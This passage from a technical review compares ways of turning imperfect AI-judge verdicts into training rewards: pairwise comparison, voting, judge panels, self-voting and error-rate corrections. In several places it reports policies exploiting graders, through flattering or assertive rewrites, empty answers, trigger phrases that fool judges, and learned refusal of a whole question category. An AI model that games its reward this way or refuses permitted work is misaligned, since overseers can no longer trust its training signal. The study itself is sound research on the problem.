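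A judge's preferences can also be inconsistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama 3 judge with 8 billion parameters preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the 70-billion model. Scoring answers by their share of wins handles this fairly well, because three answers in such a cycle get one win each. In a knockout, the winner would depend on which answers were paired first. Rankings of whole groups have a related problem, in that replacing a third answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

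A more serious problem for training is that judges are more easily swayed by surface features when they compare answers. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. Across four open judges, this reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. A policy could easily learn to exploit this error, because it can use an assertive tone on every question. Tripathi and colleagues did not train any policies to test this.

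They also tested the judges on pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. A tie was the correct result here, whereas ties wasted information in Yu's test. When the judges scored each answer separately, the two scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, they could declare a tie but did so only 2% to 7% of the time.

This reluctance to declare ties is most harmful when all the answers are bad. An accurate yes/no grader gives eight wrong answers the same reward, so the policy doesn't change. A forced ranking gives the least bad answer an advantage of +1.53, the same as the best of eight excellent answers would get. That can help if the judge can tell which wrong answer came closest to being right, but otherwise the policy learns from noise.

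In Yu's training experiment, the policy had to land a spacecraft on the left half of the pad, with rewards based only on a judge's rankings. Before training, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of left–right pairs. But early in training nearly every attempt was a crash, and the descriptions given to the judge did not include the speed of impact. In all five runs, the policy crashed every time until the end of training. With better descriptions, the policy almost always chose the left side but landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when the comparisons were correct. Even then, the judge was right only 53% of the time on crashes of similar severity. Testing the judge only on good landings would have missed this weakness.

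Finally, win shares ignore how much better one answer is than another. Yu gives the example of an option that gains 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise. It beats an option that always gives 0 in 90% of comparisons, even though its average is −1.1. (Ordinary GRPO made the same mistake in Yu's simulation, because it divides by the standard deviation.)

### Training with the same judge in different formats

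Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports, with eight reports per question and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in every run. They changed only how they turned its judgments into rewards. In their tournaments, the judge picks winners from small groups of reports, winners earn a point and advance, and the program repeats the whole tournament up to eight times. The table shows the overall score on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks on which the untrained model scored 32.1.

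| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Rubric scores, combined | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric scores, standardized separately (GDPO) | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win share over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Comparing reports clearly beat giving each one a single overall score, which had lost all its gains by the end. But rubric scores did as well as win shares once the program standardized each rubric score separately, so judging reports one at a time doesn't fully explain the single score's failure. On average, the tournaments beat win shares by only about a point. Their best setting led by more, but much of that lead seems to be luck, because scores changed erratically with the number of repeats. With groups of four, the score after 600 steps was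 50.0 with two repeats, 42.6 with three and 49.9 with four.

The same model also judged the final reports, so some of the gains may come from learning its preferences. Comparing answers in pairs does not remove that risk. When Liu and colleagues used reasoning judges to compare answers, a small Llama policy outranked much stronger models on a public benchmark, as it had when it learned to fool judges that gave scores.

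*ArenaRL* tests different comparison formats on travel-planning tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won 16.4% of comparisons with a reference model. Training raised this to 32.9% with comparisons of all pairs, 32.5% with anchor comparisons followed by a knockout, and 27.8% with anchor comparisons alone. The knockout format nearly matched the all-pairs format with half as many comparisons.

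*ArenaRL* reports a much larger advantage for comparing answers in pairs in its main experiment, with a win rate of 41.8% compared with 16.4% for separate scores. The judge that compared answers also saw the policy's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that scored them saw only the final answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the pairwise format and how much from the extra information.

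*Writing-Zero* found that a less accurate judge can train a better policy. On two sets of Chinese writing tasks, the judge that compared texts was right on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs, while a reward model that scored texts separately was right on 64.7% and 62.8%. The policy trained with comparisons scored 3.84 on the team's own test. The policy trained with separate scores got 2.83 and had begun to write gibberish and long passages of self-praise. Jia and colleagues also trained policies from a better starting model and asked people to judge the results. The evaluators preferred the comparison-trained policy in 28 cases and the score-trained one in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could be chance. The two judges also differed in their training data and in whether they wrote a critique, and the policies were trained with different algorithms, so comparing texts may not be what made the policy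 better.

### Choosing a format

Scoring answers one at a time is better when there is a reference answer or a set of tests, because it takes little compute and correct answers should tie. It also makes sense with a detailed rubric, especially if the judge is strong. Comparing answers in pairs is most promising for open-ended work where most answers are acceptable and differ only slightly, because separate scores tend to bunch together there. Early in training, when most answers fail, each answer should first have to pass an absolute check, so that the policy isn't rewarded for the best of eight failures.

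A compromise that takes less compute is to use comparisons only when training the grader. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a reward model to rank sound reasoning above flawed reasoning on the same problem, then had it score the policy's reasoning one piece at a time. The scoring judges in *J1* learned from pairs in a similar way.

None of these training experiments compares the formats on questions with known right answers, so nobody has measured how much more judging error a policy can tolerate when its reward comes from comparisons. Measuring this would require giving the same judge the same information in both formats, training several times with each, and evaluating the results without relying on that judge. One obstacle is the cost of full training runs, which *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026)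 replaced with tournaments that pick the best of eight answers. But graders that do equally well at selection can have very different effects in training, as the two reward models in *SWE-RM* showed.

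## Averaging several verdicts

A developer who keeps scoring answers one at a time can still reduce a judge's errors by collecting several verdicts on each answer, either from one judge asked repeatedly or from a panel of different judges. A developer can also skip the judge and treat the policy's most common answer to a question as correct. All three methods rely on errors cancelling out, which happens only to the extent that the errors are independent.

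### The gain from independent errors

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.5. Now take five such verdicts with independent errors, and accept an answer if at least three of them are favorable. The chance of accepting a right answer is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

Replacing 0.8 with 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.7 in the same sum gives 0.16 for a wrong answer, so J rises to 0.78.

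| Verdicts per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 0.78 |
| 9 | 98% | 10% | 0.88 |

The majority helps here because the two acceptance rates lie on opposite sides of 50%. A lenient judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a J of 0.30. A majority of five raises its J only to 0.31, and a majority of nine lowers it to 0.27, because the vote accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. Requiring four favorable verdicts out of five would raise it to 0.58.

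Using the share of favorable verdicts as the reward avoids having to choose a threshold. If half of the policy's answers are right, the gap in GRPO advantage between right and wrong answers would be 2 with a perfect grader. With the first judge, it is 1.01 for one verdict, 1.57 for a majority of five and 1.59 for the average of five.

Correlated errors shrink these gains. If every pair of verdicts has an error correlation of ρ, the average of n verdicts is only as reliable as the average of

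n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent votes.

The formula also applies to a single judge asked repeatedly. In the Japanese medical test described earlier, the best judge was wrong on about 15% of criteria in any one run and wrong twice on about 11.5%. That implies a correlation of (0.115 − 0.15²)/(0.15 × 0.85), or 0.73. Five runs of that judge are worth 1.3 votes, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.4. (If some of the repeated mistakes are really mistakes in the labels, the true correlation is lower.)

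### Asking one judge repeatedly

Measured gains from repetition can look much larger than that. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested judges on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each question with one good answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and passed only if it scored the good answer higher than all three others. In separate tests, they averaged eight scores and added one sentence to the instructions describing what matters for that type of question. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

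| Instructions | One score | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With the added criterion | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Repetition therefore added 9 to 10 points, and the criterion added 2 to 3. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved the highest result, 85.8% with both techniques, and reached 84.8% without the criterion. Lail and Markham report a gain of 13.5 points, but they measure it from the 72.3% that the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved with single scores, so the gain includes the difference between the two models.

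Much of the benefit of repetition came from breaking ties. With one whole-number score per answer, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, which counted as a failure. Averaging eight scores reduced this to 4.5%. If ties had been broken at random, with a correct result half the time, GPT-5.4 would have scored about 82% with one score and 84% with eight, a gain of 2 points instead of 10. Random choice would succeed less often in ties among three or four answers, so the remaining gain would be somewhat larger. Lail and Markham describe the techniques as "noise control, not new judgment".

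Repeated scoring can still be a cheap way to improve accuracy. About 70% of the gain came from the first three scores, and smaller judges gained the most. GPT-5.4 mini, with eight scores and the added criterion, matched the full model's eight-score result at about a quarter of the cost. Even at a sampling temperature of zero, scores varied between calls, and averaging eight of them raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

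### Polling different judges

A panel of different models should do better than one judge asked repeatedly, since the models might make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the mistakes differed among nine judges from seven developers. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and took four tests of 1,000 items each. Three tests asked about the logical relation between short texts, with the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The fourth, RewardBench, asked which of two answers was better.

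| Test | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member and usually did worse. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong on 9.1% of the MNLI items. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The three most similar pairs of judges all came from different developers, and a panel with one judge from each developer was worth only 1.9 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

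Wrong labels may account for some of the measured correlation, because a wrong label makes every judge that gets the item right appear to err. Suppose each judge errs independently on 5% of items and 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges' apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.33, although their real errors are uncorrelated. But wrong labels can't explain why the panel scored below its best member. In this example, the panel's vote would score about 97% and each judge alone about 92%.

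Giving better judges more weight did not solve the problem. The reliable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for judges whose errors are independent, even when the methods used correct answers to set the weights.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, got better results by modelling the errors that judges share. They assume that each score reflects the answer's true quality plus hidden factors, such as length or style, that sway many judges at once. They use the way the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from factors that affect the whole panel. They take the strongest panel-wide factor to be quality and estimate each answer's quality from it, without using any correct answers.

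With 11 to 20 small open models as judges, this method reduced the average rating error on all six rating tasks. The largest reduction was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, but only 9% relative to plain averaging, which did much better than voting on that task. On yes/no and preference tasks, one version of the method beat all the simpler methods on five of six datasets.

The method's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest common factor. If all the judges strongly prefer long answers, the method could measure length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a few human ratings when this seems likely.

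They also tested six content-free responses like those mentioned earlier, after giving the judges the correct answer for comparison. A majority vote accepted these responses 44% to 67% of the time. The new method always rejected two of them but still accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time. That is a real improvement for evaluation, but a policy in training can exploit even one empty response that still earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi note that neither this method nor the weighting schemes in Kohli's study had been tested in reinforcement learning.

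### When extra verdicts help training

Reinforcement learning already averages over thousands of answers, so random errors mostly slow training down. Voting removes some of these errors earlier. By the 1/J² rule for sample size, raising J from 0.5 to 0.78 reduces the number of answers needed for training by a factor of about 2.4. But each answer now needs five verdicts, so the total number of verdicts doubles. Even with fully independent errors, voting saves computing overall only if a verdict takes less than about 56% of the computing needed to write an answer. If a judge's repeated verdicts have a correlation of 0.73, nearly all of the extra calls would be wasted.

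Several verdicts per answer are most useful in the following cases:

- The number of updates is fixed. In the example with five independent verdicts, the larger gap in advantage makes early learning about 56% faster per update.
- There is little data, or the program stores each verdict and reuses it. A mistake in a stored verdict recurs like a wrong answer key, and averaging before storing makes such mistakes rarer.
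- The judge gives coarse scores that often tie, as on RewardBench 2.

None of this removes an error that all the verdicts share, and a majority vote can make such an error worse. Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers with a certain opening phrase 80% of the time, independently on each call. A majority of five calls accepts them 94% of the time, while averaging the verdicts leaves their average reward at 0.8. In the experiments with the word "python", a policy largely recovered from a trigger that worked 80% of the time but not from one that always worked, so voting could turn a temporary problem into a lasting one. Neither voting nor averaging helps when different judges make the same mistake. Policies that Yue and Vance trained on a five-judge vote still learned to refuse a whole category of questions.

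### The policy's own majority as the answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies without a judge or an answer key. For each question, the policy writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. The program then rewards the answers that match it and trains with GRPO on 32 of the 64. *TTRL* trained on each benchmark's own questions, without the official answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, so the gains are not limited to Qwen.

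Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, lower than its 36.3% on the middle level. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% on those questions, and its answers averaged 624 tokens. The untrained model seems to have got many easy questions wrong because its answers rambled until they reached the limit.

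As noted earlier, only 37% of self-voting's keys on AIME 2024 were correct at the start, but 92% of its rewards were. The rewards were more accurate because wrong answers are usually scattered. Suppose that, of 64 answers, 7 give the same wrong number, 1 is right and 56 are wrong in other ways. The wrong number becomes the key, so the program wrongly rewards 7 answers and wrongly rejects 1. But it correctly rejects the other 56, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. When the key is right, all the rewards are right. If 37% of questions have the right key and the other 63% are like the example, 92% of all rewards are right.

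That figure is less impressive than it sounds because a grader that rejected every answer would have been 87% accurate, given that the policy was right only 12.9% of the time. In the example, every rewarded answer is wrong, and J on that question is −0.11.

Other figures better explain the method's success. At the start, the most common answer made up 16.6% of all answers. If this figure describes the same samples as the 92% and the 12.9%, the vote accepted about 83% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones, which gives an overall J of about 0.77. Most of the policy's right answers came from questions it already answered fairly reliably, and the key was usually right on those questions.

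Training can also improve the majority votes that serve as the answer key. A policy that learned only to repeat its original majority answers could not be more accurate than the original vote. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above that vote on AMC, so updates on some questions must have improved the votes on others.

Collecting more answers makes the vote more stable but not necessarily more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. One is chance in which answers the policy happens to write, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. The other is a policy that favors a wrong answer, which no amount of sampling can fix. Consider a question with two possible answers:

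| Policy's accuracy on the question | Chance of a right key with 5 answers | With 65 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues propose updating the model more cautiously when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 settings, but it can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a large margin, because such an answer looks exactly like a reliable key.

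### Why self-voting collapses

Over longer training on more questions, the gains from self-voting disappear. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding the correct one. Then accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of answers per question mostly just hastened or delayed this. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

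He et al. prove that if the majority answer to a question never changes, training makes the policy give that answer every time. With a KL penalty of strength β, each ideal update multiplies the current odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). This explains why the policy becomes more certain, but not why its accuracy collapses. A policy that always gave its original majority answers would be as accurate as the original vote, which is usually more accurate than single answers. Accuracy can therefore collapse only if the majority answers get worse.

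Other results in the paper suggest that this happens when errors spread from one question to another. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one test, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The policy converged on those wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. They suspect that a small set lets the policy memorize individual answers without changing its general behavior. Consistent with this, the policy drifted about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. The same effect may explain why Zuo and colleagues, whose benchmarks had at most 500 questions, saw lasting gains.

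The starting model also matters. He et al. count a run as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct, which requires the model to give the same wrong answer on nearly every attempt at almost every question. Llama-3.1-8B reached that point within 40 steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under self-voting also gained more from training on correct answers. Using 32 answers per question instead of 8 made the collapse happen sooner.

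Average accuracy can hide the early damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which policies trained by self-voting lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tracks each question separately, recording how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes.

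A modest amount of outside evidence can break the cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the answers, so a popular wrong answer does not always win the vote. In other work that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Checking majority answers with formal proofs gave an average score of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on correct answers. In one study, only 25% to 39% of the answers a checker approved were right, but using it to weight the votes still improved on plain voting in all 15 comparisons. Using the same checker to discard answers made training worse.

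## Correcting rewards for known error rates

Instead of adding verdicts, tools or labels, a developer could correct the errors in the existing verdicts mathematically, which would take fewer resources. If the developer knows how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, a simple formula makes the rewards correct on average. In GRPO, these corrections have raised scores by a few points when the errors were random, but have brought no consistent gain when the answer key was wrong.

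### Rewards that are right on average

The corrected reward should average 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose it has the form a × r + b, where r is the grader's verdict. The grader accepts right answers at a rate of 1 − FNR and wrong ones at a rate of FPR, which gives two conditions:

a(1 − FNR) + b = 1

a × FPR + b = 0

Subtracting the second from the first leaves aJ = 1, so a = 1/J and b = −FPR/J. The corrected reward is therefore

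r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

This is the rescaling that Wang, Liu and Li used for Q-learning.

If an experimenter flips 40% of rewards at random, J is 0.2. An accepted answer then gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = +3, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.4)/0.2 = −2. A right answer averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. These averages match the true rewards, but each individual reward is far from its true value, and the variance grows quickly as J shrinks.

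| Rewards flipped | J | Accepted answer earns | Rejected answer earns | Variance of the reward for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | +1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | +1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | +1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 40% | 0.2 | +3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 45% | 0.1 | +5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 |

The correction does not change how informative the verdicts are. When 40% of verdicts are flipped, the raw rewards of right and wrong answers differ by 0.2 on average, and each has a standard deviation of 0.49. After correction, the difference is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.45. Both are five times as large, so telling right answers from wrong ones takes as many samples as before.

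### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes b, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes a. Take a group of eight with two accepted answers. After correction for 40% flips, the rewards are +3 and −2, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 2.17. The advantages come out at +1.73 and −0.58, exactly as they did with rewards of 1 and 0. (The exception is a grader with a negative J. Dividing by J then reverses every advantage, which turns a misleading grader into a useful one if the developer knows that J is negative.)

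To have any effect, the correction must avoid this step. El Mansouri and colleagues either use Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or keep GRPO and divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. For the estimate, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the grader's errors should have added.

That estimate is rough when the group is small, and they sampled five answers per question. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, a single accepted answer out of five would get an advantage of +2.0 without correction and +4.0 with it. If the grader accepts three of the five, the advantage of each rises only from +0.82 to +0.94. The correction therefore adds the most weight to lone acceptances, which on hard questions are the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

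Random errors with a positive J do not change the direction of the average update on a question, so a correction can change only the update's size. In Dr. GRPO, with one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Optimizers such as Adam largely undo a change in the scale of the whole update, but this correction enlarges only the reward term and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. It should therefore have nearly the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by J. Lowering that coefficient directly might achieve much of the benefit without a correction formula.

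### Results with random errors

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct rewards at known rates. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr. GRPO. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%.

| FPR, FNR | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
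| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Across both benchmarks, the losses without correction range from 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 30.7 points for the smaller Llama at a J of 0.1. The correction helped in all 16 comparisons, so the effect is probably real. But when noise was heavy, it usually recovered only a small part of the loss. On MATH at a J of 0.3, for example, it recovered 6.7 of the 27.4 points that Qwen3-4B had lost.

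The smaller Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones in three of five settings. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, since they appear to have run each setting only once.

Their experiments with GRPO show how large chance differences can be. In one version, they corrected the rewards but divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. They argue that this division cancels the correction exactly, so this version should have matched ordinary GRPO. With one reward model as the grader, it scored 72.8% and ordinary GRPO scored 76.5%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points from the full correction in the same experiments.

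With real reward models, the error rates have to be estimated from labeled data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, made half of the correct answers wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes. On GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B trained with AceMath-7B-RM, which rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of right ones, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points.

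These gains relied on a calibration set of about 1,500 questions with known answers. A natural comparison would be to train on those questions with an exact checker. The number of labels needed to estimate J grows as 1/J². By the paper's bound, estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 right and 1,800 wrong answers if J is 0.7, and about 22,000 of each if J is 0.2. But precision may matter little in Dr. GRPO if a 20% error in J has no more effect than a 20% change in the KL coefficient.

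El Mansouri and colleagues did not use clipping in their main runs, so they tested its effect in 50-step runs with the smaller Llama. The scores below are for an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%.

| Clipping | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Standard (ε = 0.2) | 48.5% | 56.2% |
| Very tight | 34.4% | 33.1% |

Standard clipping alone helped about as much as the correction alone, and the two together helped more. Part of the damage in the main experiments therefore came from leaving out clipping, a safeguard that most training programs include.

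### Estimating the error rate during training

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on rule-based checkers that reject right answers, such as one that marks 12/36 wrong because the key has 1/3. Their backward correction makes the reward unbiased, as the formula above does, and needs both error rates. Their forward correction needs only the FNR, which they estimate throughout training to keep it current as the policy changes.

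To see how one rate can be enough, give each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − FNR). The average weights are then

right answers: (1 − FNR) × FNR − FNR × (1 − FNR) = 0

wrong answers: FPR × FNR − (1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) = −J

On average, the update leaves right answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely. As long as J is positive, the FPR affects only the strength of this effect. The two weights always differ by 1, so subtracting the group's mean would erase this correction too. Gupta and Joshi note that both kinds of correction therefore come after normalization.

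To estimate the FNR, the program sends about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small language model. Suppose the rule accepts 300 of 1,000 answers and rejects 700. The small model checks 70 of the rejected answers and judges 7 correct, which suggests that about 70 of the 700 are correct. If all the accepted answers are correct too, the FNR is 70/370, or 19%. This estimate is too low if the rule accepted some wrong answers or if the small model also rejected some correct ones.

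According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it, when the researchers made the rule reject right answers in certain formats. With real checkers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Uncorrected noise also hurt performance outside the training task. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

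### Wrong answer keys break the correction

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on mathematics problems with 50% wrong labels. Given the true noise rate, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. On BIRD, the database questions with human errors, it did not consistently improve results, and it made GPT-OSS-120B significantly worse. Runs with the correction ended 5.1 to 16.3 points below runs on repaired data.

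The correction assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected and every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. When the answer key contains mistakes, these chances depend on whether the key is right for that question. If the FPR is 10% and the FNR is 50% over the whole dataset, the formula gives every accepted answer a reward of +2.25. A wrong answer that matches a wrong key therefore gets the same reward as a right answer that matches a right key, and the correction strengthens both.

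Using separate error rates for each question would solve the problem in principle. In the earlier example of a wrong key, the FPR was 0.5 and J was −0.5. With these rates, the formula gives accepted answers a reward of −1 and rejected answers +1. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they should. But finding these rates means discovering that the key is wrong, and anyone who knows that can replace the key or drop the question.

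Exploitable errors break the same assumption. The grader discussed earlier, which accepted every answer with a trigger, had a J of 0.95. Correcting for its FPR of 5% gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected ones −0.05, so an answer with a trigger still earns as much as a right answer. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable error.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does not use error rates. The method trains only on rejections and treats an acceptance as meaning that the grader found no fault. This works well with a test suite that misses bugs but rarely fails a correct program. It would work badly with a wrong answer key, because the grader would then reject every right answer. Rejections also show the policy what to avoid but not what to write instead.

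### What audits add

No formula based only on the training record can fix accepted mistakes in general. Moya and colleagues proved that these mistakes cannot be detected from the record, and they extend the argument to reducing them. Suppose a grader accepts two answers, A and B, and only one is correct. The grader's verdicts are the same whichever one it is, so a training program that uses only those verdicts makes the same update. If the update makes B less likely without making A less likely, it helps when A is correct and does harm when B is correct. The same argument applies to a KL penalty or any other restraint that depends only on the policy and the grader.

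An audit reveals whether a particular accepted answer is right. A correction that lowers the probability of accepted answers that fail the audit can also lower the probability of right answers, because answers share parameters. This happened at first in a small simulation. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the accepted answers consist of all the right answers and the accepted mistakes, so any probability that the correction takes from the mistakes must go to right answers.

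A policy with two parameters shows how this works. Let the direction that raises acceptance be (1, 0), and let the direction that raises accepted mistakes be (0.6, 0.8). Without audits, training moves along (1, 0). Acceptance then rises at a rate of 1, of which 0.6 is mistakes and 0.4 is right answers. The audit correction pushes against (0.6, 0.8), but only its second component, 0.8, is independent of acceptance. With strength λ, the rates become

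accepted mistakes: 0.6 − 0.64λ

right answers: 0.4 + 0.64λ

They still add up to 1. Mistakes become rarer once λ is above 0.94, and a weaker correction only slows their growth.

In the digit-replacement experiment described earlier, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers brought the final share of right answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them added only 2 points. The model had to unlearn only one kind of mistake, copying a wrong hint in the prompt, so auditing a few answers gave a lot of information about the rest. The guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted mistake the policy makes. It also fails if the grader rejects right answers, because the total share of right answers can then drop while the accepted share rises.

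Rechecking a random sample of the policy's current answers, both accepted and rejected, gives up-to-date estimates of the FPR and the FNR. It can also show whether the errors cluster on certain questions or phrases, in which case a single pair of rates is unsuitable for correcting the rewards.

### Repairing the grader

A developer who runs second checks can also use them to change the verdicts directly. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a common rule-based mathematics checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were right. (This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the FNR.) An answer counted as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found that 199 were right.

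Their remedy is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that checks only the answers the rule has rejected and restores those it classifies as right. Suppose a rule rejects 40% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the second model restores 80% of the wrongly rejected answers and accepts 5% of wrong answers, the FNR falls to 8%, the FPR rises to 5%, and J increases from 0.60 to 0.87.

When the rule rejects every answer in a group, the formula gives them all the same corrected reward, so their advantages stay at zero. Rechecking the answers with a language model can recover such a group. In one comparison, the rule found no correct answer to 50% of the training questions, while the language models found none for 35%. For the 15% of questions that make up the difference, the policy had given at least one correct answer that the rule rejected.

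Training with the second look raised the average over four tests by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and added 6% to the time per step. Most of that gain came from a test of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because the answers are hard to check. The average gains on the other three tests were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The rule was also known to fail on the training questions, so the gains would probably be smaller with a typical dataset.

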